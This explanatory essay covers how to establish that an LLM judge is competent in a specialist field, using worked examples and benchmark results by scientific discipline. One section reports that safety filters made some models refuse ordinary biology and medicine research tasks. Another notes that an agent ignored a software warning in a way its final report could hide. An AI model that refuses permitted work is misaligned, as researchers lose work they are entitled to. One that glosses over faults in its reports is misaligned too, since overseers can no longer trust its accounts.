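# How to show that a language model is a reliable evaluator in a particular field

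## What it means for an evaluator to be competent in a field

An evaluator is a person or system that gives a verdict on someone else's work, such as a grade, a ranking or a decision to accept. Until recently, nearly all evaluators of specialist work were people who knew the subject. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this work, including grading answers, reviewing papers and screening research for errors. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. The judge also includes the prompt (the model's instructions), the rubric (the list of criteria) and any tools, such as a search engine or a calculator.

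Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the work under evaluation, $C$ is the context (the prompt, any examples, any earlier conversation), $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, and $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model, which generates the verdict $\mathcal{E}$ piece by piece from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. A verdict is therefore generated text like any other, and a change to anything in $C$ can alter it while the work $x$ stays the same.

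That text may be a score, say from 1 to 10, or a plain pass or fail. The judge may also choose the better of two answers, with or without the option of a tie, or rank a longer list. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats ranking a longer list as a separate form. The judge may also write criticism in prose, either alone or to explain a score. The form limits how the judgment can be used. For example, an editor can learn from a choice between two manuscripts which is better, but not whether either is fit to print.

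LLM judges are most attractive where experts are few. Expert assessment is thorough, but it is also expensive, hard to scale up and not always consistent. Gu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges might help with academic peer review, where submissions have grown sharply. But someone has to check the judge, and the people able to do so are the same few experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a preliminary study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, compared several candidate judges without an expert. According to the report, this comparison cannot show whether any of them is correct. Establishing that takes a human specialist, and grading many examples, even from a single model, is a lot of work for one person.

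### The 2023 result on general chat

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as creative writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes for the better one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first question of each conversation, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. By the same measure, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 87% of the time on a further 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous chatbots.

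This finding gave people good reason to use LLM judges for ranking chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about specialist work, partly because the 85% figure excludes ties and so rests on only 859 of the 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people falls to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% for random verdicts. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two chatbots were, rising from about 70% when they were nearly equal to close to 100% when one was far better.

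A larger difficulty is that the votes measured preference rather than correctness. Zheng and colleagues asked people which answer served the user better and treated their preferences as the standard. In toxicology or number theory, the usual question is whether a claim is right, and a majority of readers can prefer a wrong answer. Voters also avoided much of the specialist difficulty because they could skip up to five questions and see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions.

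It is also unclear how much judgement the votes require. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that see only the surface form of two answers. These reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in the same set of questions. GPT-4's 85% agreement is well above that, so surface form is unlikely to explain all of it, but a judge can match many of the votes in this set without following the content.

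*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for documenting LLM judges, observes that users often treat earlier studies as sufficient validation and use a judge on new tasks without testing it there. Results from healthcare show why this is risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, but alignment varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. The review leaves open which clinical tasks such judges should be trusted to evaluate.

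### The five parts of a claim of competence

A claim that an evaluator is competent has a definite, testable meaning only if it specifies five things: the system, the decision it makes, the population of cases, the reference standard, and how often the system's decisions may differ from that standard. The evaluator is competent if its decisions differ from the standard no more often than this limit allows.

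The same is true of diagnostic tests in medicine. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of such tests, write that "sensitivity and specificity are not fixed test properties". (Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property sought, such as a disease or a flaw, that the test marks as having it. Specificity is the share of cases without the property that the test marks as lacking it.) Both vary with the setting, the kind of patient tested and the standard for deciding who is really ill. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, go further and say researchers should fix the population, the condition, the test, the measure of accuracy and a rule for spoiled results, such as a blurred scan, before a study begins. The five parts here closely resemble that list.

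The system comes first because small changes to it can greatly affect its reliability. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the standard prompt, it failed 14 times out of 20. With a prompt that told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand without seeing the two answers, it failed 3 times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared different models as judges and found none that was best on all four of their datasets. They also note that results can depend on the parser, the code that reads the verdict out of the model's text. In one of their experiments, the parser recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. They had not logged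 how often this happened, so they did not treat the result as a clean estimate. Companies also update or withdraw their models without notice, as Chehbouni and colleagues note, so a test from March may describe a system that no longer exists in June.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, describes a fully specified judge. The model, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order and with no indication of who wrote the candidate's text. The rubric gives 90 of its 100 points to the four steps of a German legal opinion, which are to pose the question, define the rule, apply it to the facts and conclude. *BenGER* compares this judge with several human graders on part of the material. The comparison supports this particular judge, and a judge with a different model or rubric would need its own test.

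The same verdict can inform different decisions. Bossuyt and colleagues distinguish a test that replaces an existing one from a test used before it to sort cases or after it to add information. A judge that picks out papers for an editor to read closely can be useful even if it raises many false alarms, but a judge that rejects papers by itself can be allowed only a few.

The population is the set of cases on which someone will actually use the judge. Researchers tend to overstate a test's accuracy through their choice of cases. Fierenz and colleagues warn that if researchers include clear cases and leave out hard ones, the test looks more accurate than it will be in practice. The rise from 70% to nearly 100% agreement in the 2023 chat study is the same effect in an LLM judge. Comparing only good chatbots with bad ones would have produced a high agreement figure.

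A reference standard is the set of verdicts against which one checks the evaluator, usually from experts, a proof checker or a later outcome. It is the best method available, but it can still be wrong. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) describes three ways in which studies use experts: to write or annotate reference answers, to rate the same outputs as the judge, or to review a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards. The review ranks reference answers as the strongest of these because they provide a standard independent of the judge. The experts in the reviewed studies included both graduate students and specialists with 10 to 30 years of experience, and six studies did not specify who their experts were.

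The last thing to specify is how much error to tolerate. Chehbouni and colleagues say that what counts as good enough depends on the task, which is surely right. They also allow that moderate agreement may be enough if it matches the state of the art. This is harder to accept for a consequential decision, because the best available judge may still be too poor to use. The tolerance has to be based on how serious the mistakes would be. It usually has to be two numbers, one for missed flaws and one for false alarms, because the two are rarely equally serious.

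### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a journal holds 200 toxicology analyses, and a panel of toxicologists has established that 40 of them contain a serious flaw. An LLM judge reads all 200 and flags the ones it classifies as flawed.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The judge catches 36 of the 40 flawed analyses, so its sensitivity is 90%. It passes 144 of the 160 sound ones, so its specificity is also 90%. Its verdict matches the panel's in 36 + 144 = 180 of the 200 cases, a raw agreement of 90%.

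An author who receives one of the judge's 52 flags can't assume it is right, because only 36 of them (69%) are. Nearly a third of the flagged analyses are sound. This happens because the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property, is only 20% here (40 out of 200). Sound analyses outnumber flawed ones four to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces many false alarms. At a lower base rate, an even smaller share of the same judge's flags would be right.

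Raw agreement can also be high when a judge catches no flawed analyses. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the panel on all 160 sound analyses and scores 80%, with a sensitivity of zero, so a score of 90% is less impressive than it seems.

Whether the judge in the table is competent depends on the decision it is used for, even when the system, the cases and the reference standard stay the same. Suppose the journal sends the flagged analyses to a toxicologist, lets the rest through, and can tolerate flaws in 5% of what it lets through. The toxicologist then reads 52 analyses instead of 200, and 4 of the 148 that pass unread are flawed. That is 2.7%, so on these cases the judge is within tolerance. Now suppose the journal automatically rejects every flagged analysis and can accept mistakes in 10% of its rejections. Then 16 of the 52 rejections are mistakes, or 31%, which is well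 above the limit.

### Ability, repeatability and confidence

A model that can answer a question correctly may still misjudge other answers to it, so a high exam score cannot replace a test of judging. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and it correctly answered $280. When they asked it to judge two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it endorsed $295 and wrote out a sum with the three correct subtotals and the wrong total. A current model would probably not make this particular mistake, but it could still misjudge answers to questions it can solve.

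Repeatability means giving the same verdict again on the same case. Measurement specialists call this reliability, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. It is useful but is little evidence that the verdicts are right, since a judge that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer stuck at one reading. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and on 77.5% when the prompt included three worked examples. Its agreement with people stayed about the same. Repeating the cases cannot show whether a steady verdict measures the right thing, which is a question of validity.

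Many judges can attach a probability to a verdict. A judge is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Good calibration is useful, but it is not the same as competence. Suppose a judge reads each of the 200 toxicology analyses and reports a 20% chance of a serious flaw every time. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 20% of the analyses are flawed, but it doesn't help the journal find them. The judge in the table might instead claim 99% certainty for every verdict while being right 90% of the time. It would be overconfident but still within tolerance for choosing which analyses the toxicologist reads.

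## Why language models do better in some sciences than in others

Language models score higher in some disciplines than in others, sometimes by a wide margin. Four recent tests give results by discipline, but only one measures how well models judge papers. The other three measure how well models answer questions or predict experimental results, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models judge.

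### How large the differences are

In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models score the scientific value of 300 papers, 50 from each of six disciplines, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference standard is a weighted formula of seven measurements, with no expert grading. Citations count for 29.5% of the formula, the journal's standing for 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team for 10.1%. Most models did better when they could first look up a paper's record in a bibliographic database, including its citation count, journal and authors.

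The main measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of papers and $d_i$ is the difference between paper $i$'s place in the model's ranking and its place in the reference ranking. Identical rankings give 1, random ones average 0, and exactly reversed ones give −1. With database access, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max reached 0.78 in physics, 0.69 in finance, 0.57 in chemistry, 0.53 in mathematics, 0.46 in biology and 0.31 in medicine. By the usual approximation, 50 papers leave a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.87 for physics and 0.03 to 0.54 for medicine. The gap between those two is unlikely to be chance on this test, but the order of the disciplines in between could easily be.

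A second score in the same study measures how far the model's numbers are from the formula's and converts the error into points out of 100. On this score, the order seems to be reversed for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, with physics as its worst discipline.

| Model | Physics | Finance | Maths | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 70.4 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
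| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 15.8 | 58.6 | 51.6 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.3 | 60.8 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 42.3 |

Doubao may have done badly in physics because it had trouble with the database used for that discipline. Gao and colleagues instead take its result as a sign that the gap between disciplines depends partly on each model's training mix. But outside physics, Doubao is within four points of Qwen in every discipline, so it failed at physics rather than reversed the order of the disciplines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 failed at physics too, which Gao and colleagues blame on an unstable run. Physics is also the only discipline whose records come from NASA's Astrophysics Data System, while the others come from the OpenAlex database, so a model that used the NASA database badly would produce the same pattern.

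*HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 multiple-choice questions in each of six disciplines. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 84.5% correctly in mathematics, 70.5% in physics and 62.5% in biology. The nine models averaged 65.6% in mathematics and 50.2% in biology. When the questions were about a paper given to the model, however, GPT-5 did much better in biology (90.7%) than in mathematics (59.3%).

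Other researchers found much smaller gaps. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The models averaged 35.6% in chemistry, 34.7% in biology and 31.8% in materials science, and the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9% overall. Scores differed more between subfields than between disciplines. Within chemistry, the models averaged 41.6% on organic questions and 30.5% on inorganic ones. The three disciplines' averages are close partly because 514 of the questions span two or more disciplines and count toward the average of each.

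*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding of the four tests. AI agents (models that can search the web and run programs) received the description of a real experiment and had up to eight hours to rank the possible conditions by outcome. A typical task was to order 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The test had 100 public tasks from recent papers and 16 private ones from unpublished experiments. Of the 13 set-ups tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with an adjusted average correlation of 0.478 on the 44 public tasks that counted for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100 public tasks at medium effort.

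The average scores were 0.394 in medicine, 0.378 in materials science, 0.294 in chemistry and 0.290 in biology. Tu and colleagues could not distinguish these differences from chance (P = 0.18). Scores on single tasks varied far more, from −0.16 to 0.70 when averaged over the set-ups. The materials science average hides the sharpest contrast, which involves one family of battery electrolytes in the private tasks. Every set-up ranked the electrolytes accurately by conductivity, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. No set-up scored above 0.07 when asked for the range of voltages that the electrolytes withstand, and the lowest score was −0.55.

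Researchers have suggested several causes for the gaps that do appear, but only one, refusals, has direct evidence. The evidence for the others ranges from suggestive to almost nonexistent.

### How much of a field's writing is in the training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The terms, facts and standard arguments of a well-covered field appear in that collection much more often than those of a small field. If coverage were the main cause of the differences in performance between fields, models should do best in the fields with the largest literatures, and extra training on scientific text should help.

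Neither prediction fits the evidence well. Biomedicine has one of the largest literatures of any field, yet models scored lowest in biology on Zhang and colleagues' general questions, and Qwen's judgments of papers had their lowest correlation in medicine. In Han and colleagues' laboratory test, four models built for science averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general-purpose models. As Han and colleagues point out, the two groups also differ in size and in the rest of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on scientific text.

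Gao and colleagues attribute the lead in physics to richer coverage in the training text, but they did not measure coverage, and companies rarely publish what their training text contains. Coverage probably makes some difference in an obscure subfield. It is still a conjecture that coverage explains why one whole discipline scores above another.

Reading a lot about a field can also mislead a model, because it learns what usually happens there, while an evaluator often has to notice exceptions. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, the set-ups' rankings agreed with one another (0.52) much more than with the measured results (0.33). When the conditions differed in a number such as temperature or concentration, a quarter of the submitted rankings rose or fell steadily with that number, compared with only 11% of the measured ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the tendency, since Tu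 and colleagues had tried to leave out experiments that strictly follow such a trend. Han and colleagues found a similar fault in their test, where 21.5% of the median model's errors came mainly from trusting familiar patterns over the image in the question.

### Whether a program can check the answers

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded attempts. This is cheapest when a program can give the reward, for example by comparing a number with the known answer, running code or checking a formal proof. Mathematics has an endless supply of such problems. In much of biology and medicine, checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's opinion, and both are slow and expensive.

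The explanation predicts that models with a lot of this training should have a particular lead in mathematics, and that models without it should not. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a rough test. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, but gave R1 far more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, code and logic. Zhang and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers on the general questions:

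| | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Astronomy | Geography | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 57.5 |
| Difference | +20.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −8.5 | −2.5 |

With 200 questions in each discipline, a difference of less than about nine points could be due to chance, so only the gain in mathematics is clear. Other models in the same test fit the pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024 before this kind of training was common, did slightly worse in mathematics (32.5%) than in biology (38.0%). Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a later model trained to reason, scored 71.5% in mathematics and 50.0% in biology.

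The comparison of R1 with V3 is decent evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which helps more with a calculation than with recalling a fact about soils. V3 also had some training of the same kind, so it is not a pure control.

The two DeepSeek models show little sign of transfer between disciplines. The training that added 20 points in mathematics added nothing measurable in the other five disciplines. On questions about a paper supplied as text, R1 scored slightly lower than V3, 93.4% against 96.2%. All these questions have one right answer, so the results don't show whether the training helps with open-ended work, such as judging a paper's importance. The two models also differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. A controlled study would train some copies of one model on checkable problems and others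 on open-ended tasks, then test every copy on both.

Longer reasoning did not help with laboratory predictions either. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum effort on the same 100 tasks. The maximum setting typically took 4.8 times as long and scored 0.409, compared with 0.431 for medium. At maximum effort, the model's first complete ranking was as good as its final one, and its revisions moved pairs of conditions into the right order no more often than random swaps would. A model can often check a step in mathematics by working it out again, but here it had no measurements to check its predictions against.

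### What experts know but seldom write down

Experts know things that papers seldom spell out, such as which control experiment a claim needs or which quantity determines an outcome. A model trained on text may never learn them, and a rubric written by a non-specialist won't include them. If this is a major reason models do worse in some sciences, their errors there should mostly be in choosing what matters, and better tools should not help much.

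Many of the failures that Tu and colleagues describe are of this kind. One task was to rank eight light-emitting molecules by quantum yield, the share of absorbed light that a molecule re-emits. All thirteen set-ups ran quantum-chemical calculations, for between 4.7 and 8 hours, but the choice of what to calculate mattered more than the calculation itself. Five set-ups ranked the molecules by the competing ways in which they lose energy and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly they emit light and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Across the whole benchmark, no family of methods had a detectable link with the score.

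It is less clear that the missing knowledge was unwritten. The principle behind the better rankings may well be in textbooks, and the agents that missed it may have failed to apply it. Unwritten knowledge could explain a gap between disciplines only if it mattered more in one than in another, and the results don't show that it does. The explanation is plausible, and complaints that AI reviewers ignore a field's norms are consistent with it, but none of these studies tested it.

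### Images, instruments and notation

Much scientific evidence is visual. A materials scientist reads diffraction patterns and a biologist reads gels, and a model that misreads them will misjudge the conclusions. Han and colleagues removed the images from their questions and ran all 28 models again. Accuracy fell for every model, by 14.5 percentage points on average, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.7% to 19.9%. A large fall was to be expected, because they had removed or revised questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Their analysis of wrong answers is more informative. For the median model, about a third of the errors came mainly from reading a figure imprecisely, such as taking a wrong value from a curve.

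Tools help with this to some extent. Han and colleagues let eleven models search the web, and let ten of them also run code on the images. All eleven improved, the best model from 54.9% to 56.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash from 36.6% to 45.5%. Poor image reading therefore causes some of the models' wrong answers. It may not explain the differences between disciplines, though, because nearly all the questions in every discipline depended on images.

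Notation may be a separate obstacle. In *SciMIF*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took existing science questions and added requirements for the answer, such as a unit, a number of decimal places or a standard way of naming molecules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all of a question's requirements on 78.1% of questions in materials science, 72.8% in biology, 69.6% in physics, 61.6% in geography and 46.3% in chemistry. All eleven models did worst in chemistry.

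Images can't be the reason, because the chemistry questions have none. Chemical notation is a more likely reason, since one wrong symbol can describe a different molecule. But the chemistry questions may just be harder. Shen and colleagues included more kinds of scientific requirement in chemistry than in the other fields, and eight types of task compared with three or four. The study covers only conventions stated in the prompt, so it can't show how models handle conventions that experts leave unstated.

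Mistakes in representing a molecule can make predictions much worse, as a task from Tu and colleagues shows. Three agents used the same kinds of calculation to predict how well various molecules would assist a cobalt catalyst. One scored 0.83 and the other two scored −0.43. The agents were modelling different chemistry because one had built a molecule with the wrong arrangement in space and another had left out hydrogen atoms, despite a software warning that they were missing. Someone who read only the final report of such a run could easily think the method was sound.

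### Refusals in biology and medicine

Some models do worse in biology and medicine because they decline to answer. AI companies use automatic filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and the filters also catch ordinary research. In the study by Tu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks and its Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. Both refused every task in medicine and most in biology and chemistry, but few in materials science. Most of the other eleven set-ups refused none, and the rest refused one or two.

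A model's rank can depend on how refusals are counted. The automatic scoring gives −1 to any run that submits no valid ranking. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 came last of the thirteen models, averaging −0.537, and Opus 5.5 came second to last, averaging −0.329. With refusals left out, Opus 5.5 came first. Tu and colleagues checked whether it had skipped the hard tasks. The other models scored only 0.023 lower on the tasks left out for Opus 5.5 than on the tasks that counted, a difference well within chance.

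Much of Opus 5.5's apparent weakness in biology is due to a filter that causes refusals. Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and the model refused 500 of their 1,116 questions. It scored 44.8% in organic chemistry but 12.2% in biochemistry. Its predecessor, Opus 5, which refused far fewer questions in most of these tests, scored 42.7% in biochemistry. Across all disciplines, Opus 5.5 correctly answered 342 of the 616 questions it did not refuse, or 55.5%, although those questions may not be typical in difficulty.

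A score that excludes refusals describes what a model can do when it answers, but a journal needs to know what happens on all its cases. In the example of the 200 toxicology analyses, the judge caught 36 of the 40 flawed ones. Suppose a filter now blocks half of the analyses, flawed and sound alike. On the rest, the judge is as good as before, flagging 18 of 20 flawed analyses and 8 of 80 sound ones. If the journal lets the blocked analyses through unread, 22 of the 174 that pass are flawed, which is 12.6% and well above the limit of 5%. If the journal sends them to the toxicologist, only 2 flawed analyses pass, but she has to read 126 analyses rather than 52.

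A refusal therefore counts as missing competence in the sense used here, even if the model has all the knowledge it needs. However, more training in toxicology would not stop refusals caused by a filter. The company could remove the problem, or make it worse, overnight by changing the filter.

### From a gap in scores to a gap in competence

Apart from refusals, a gap between disciplines can come from the tests as easily as from the models. A simple way to see this is to write the score of model $m$ in discipline $d$ as

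$$S_{md} = \mu + a_m + b_d + c_{md} + e_{md}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how good the model is in general, $b_d$ is how far all models are above or below average in the discipline, $c_{md}$ is any special strength of this model there, and $e_{md}$ is chance. The trouble lies in $b_d$, which mixes how hard the discipline is for language models with how hard the questions happen to be. Testing more models does not separate the two, because every model gets the same questions. Giving the test to specialists would help. If biologists also did worse on the biology questions than mathematicians did on the mathematics, the questions would be a likely part of the reason.

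The selection of questions can create or hide a gap between disciplines. Tu and colleagues chose most of their public tasks partly for suitable difficulty, which they judged mainly from trial runs of GPT-6 Astra. If Astra solved nearly all of the tasks in a discipline, or almost none, this selection would have removed the tasks that best showed how that discipline differed from the others. This may partly explain why the gaps between disciplines in their results are small.

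The format of the questions also matters. The reversal between GPT-5's mathematics and biology results coincided with a change in question sources. Some of the material on supplied papers comes from existing collections such as PubMedQA, whose biomedical questions are answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third of these questions right if the three answers were equally common. If PubMedQA supplied many of the biology questions, as seems likely, their format could account for some of the 90.7%.

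Old public collections can also be contaminated, which means that their questions or answers were in the training text. Models can then look better than they are in disciplines with many well-known question sets. Tu and colleagues used their 16 private tasks to check for this. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups still beat random ranking on these tasks, so memorization can't explain all of their success, but 16 tasks are too few to compare disciplines.

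Small samples limit the other comparisons too. Science Prediction Universe has 12 tasks in medicine, and Han and colleagues have 19 questions in physiology. They call their comparisons between disciplines observational, meaning that the comparisons do not establish a cause.

In the one test of judging, the reference standard may favour physics. Gao and colleagues derived the weights in their formula from 998 papers on quantum physics and applied them to every discipline, though they acknowledge that the weights may not suit other fields. If medical researchers value different things in a paper, a judge that applied their standards would score badly in medicine. The model could also look up citation counts and journals, which the formula uses, so a high correlation partly measures how well the model rebuilt the formula. On the three components closest to originality (new concepts, distinctive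 content and disruption of earlier work), correlations were near zero in every mode. So even the correlation of 0.78 in physics is weak evidence that the model can recognise a good physics paper.

The special strengths of particular models, $c_{md}$, are easier to study, because comparing two models on the same questions cancels the difficulty of the test. Tu and colleagues found that models have repeatable strengths on particular tasks, but discipline accounted for only 5% of the variation in these strengths, a share they could not clearly distinguish from chance (P = 0.08). This result doesn't measure how far scores in different fields rise and fall together, but it gives little sign that some models are especially strong in chemistry and others in biology.

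Whether a gap between disciplines matters, even one measured fairly, depends on how many errors a journal will accept. If GPT-5's scores of 84.5% in mathematics and 62.5% in biology came from verdicts on a fair sample of a journal's cases, its error rates would be 15.5% and 37.5%. The journal could then use it only in mathematics if it accepted up to 20% errors, in neither field if it accepted up to 10%, and in both if it accepted up to 40%.

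## Whether general ability is evidence of competence in a field

A journal that has never tested a language model on its own papers can still look up how the model ranks in general. The case for trusting a high rank has three steps:

1. Models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) tend to do well on others.
2. This happens because the models differ in a general ability that every benchmark partly measures.
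3. So the model that leads overall can be trusted in a field where nobody has tested it.

Good evidence supports step 1. Step 2 is a fair summary of the scores, although researchers disagree about the cause. Step 3 doesn't follow even if the other two are true.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks across the models tested on both. It kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others, which left 15 or 17 (its page gives both numbers). The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The four categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't show how well performance in one science predicts performance in another.

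A correlation of 0.68 is weaker than it may sound. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the probability that two models come in the same order on both benchmarks is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. For 0.68 this gives about 75%, and for 0.79 about 80%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

Even these figures are probably too high for someone choosing between current models, because the comparisons include models released years apart. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Those results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put these two models in the same order, but the order of two models released in the same month could easily change from one test to another.

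Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that among 19 models, a straight-line trend over release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five well-known benchmarks. All 28 pairs of eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.96. A pair outside those eight, HumanEval (a coding test) and MMLU-Pro (a set of hard exam questions), had a correlation of only 0.04, though few models had scores on both.

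### One general ability or several

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for a general ability in a table of scores. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most:

$$G_m = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j z_{mj}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

Here $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $j$, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, and $K$ is the number of benchmarks. The analysis then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with $G$, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, the first component would account for a share $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$ of the variation. For five benchmarks, that share would be 20% if they were uncorrelated and 77% if every correlation were 0.71.

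In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. The main benchmarks all have similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model scores high on this component by doing well on nearly all of them. Epoch filled in each of the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes the component look somewhat stronger than it is.

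The second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce. It has positive weights on tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

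Other studies find one dominant component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In Krakauer's data, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. This fell to 77% after he removed the trend over release dates, so a general factor remains but is weaker.

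Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. Its share fell from 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months. Both groups are very small, and his significance tests did not confirm a second factor in any period. He reports that most of the correlations left after he subtracted the general factor were negative, which he takes as a sign that models trade one skill for another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. With five similar benchmarks they would average −0.25, close to his average of −0.24.

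None of this explains why a general factor exists, and Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because companies pay to improve them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for an untested field, because in a contingent world a small field that no company has trained for may gain little from progress elsewhere. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. DeepSeek-R1's gain in mathematics, which did not carry over to other disciplines, is also evidence for that view.

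Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect size, because larger models do better on most tests. His alternative treats size and ability separately. Size helps to predict abilities, which then produce the scores, with some measurement error. On a large public set of results, this method removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error.

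*ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* points out that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the tested models differ. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, causes no variation in the scores, so no factor appears for it. Suppose that spotting flaws in toxicology papers takes an ability that all current models lack. The general factor could still account for nearly all the variation in the benchmark scores, and the journal couldn't tell from it that the ability was missing.

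### Predicting success from what a task demands

The same team developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that does not depend on comparing models with one another. It replaces the single general ability with a profile of 18 abilities (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*).

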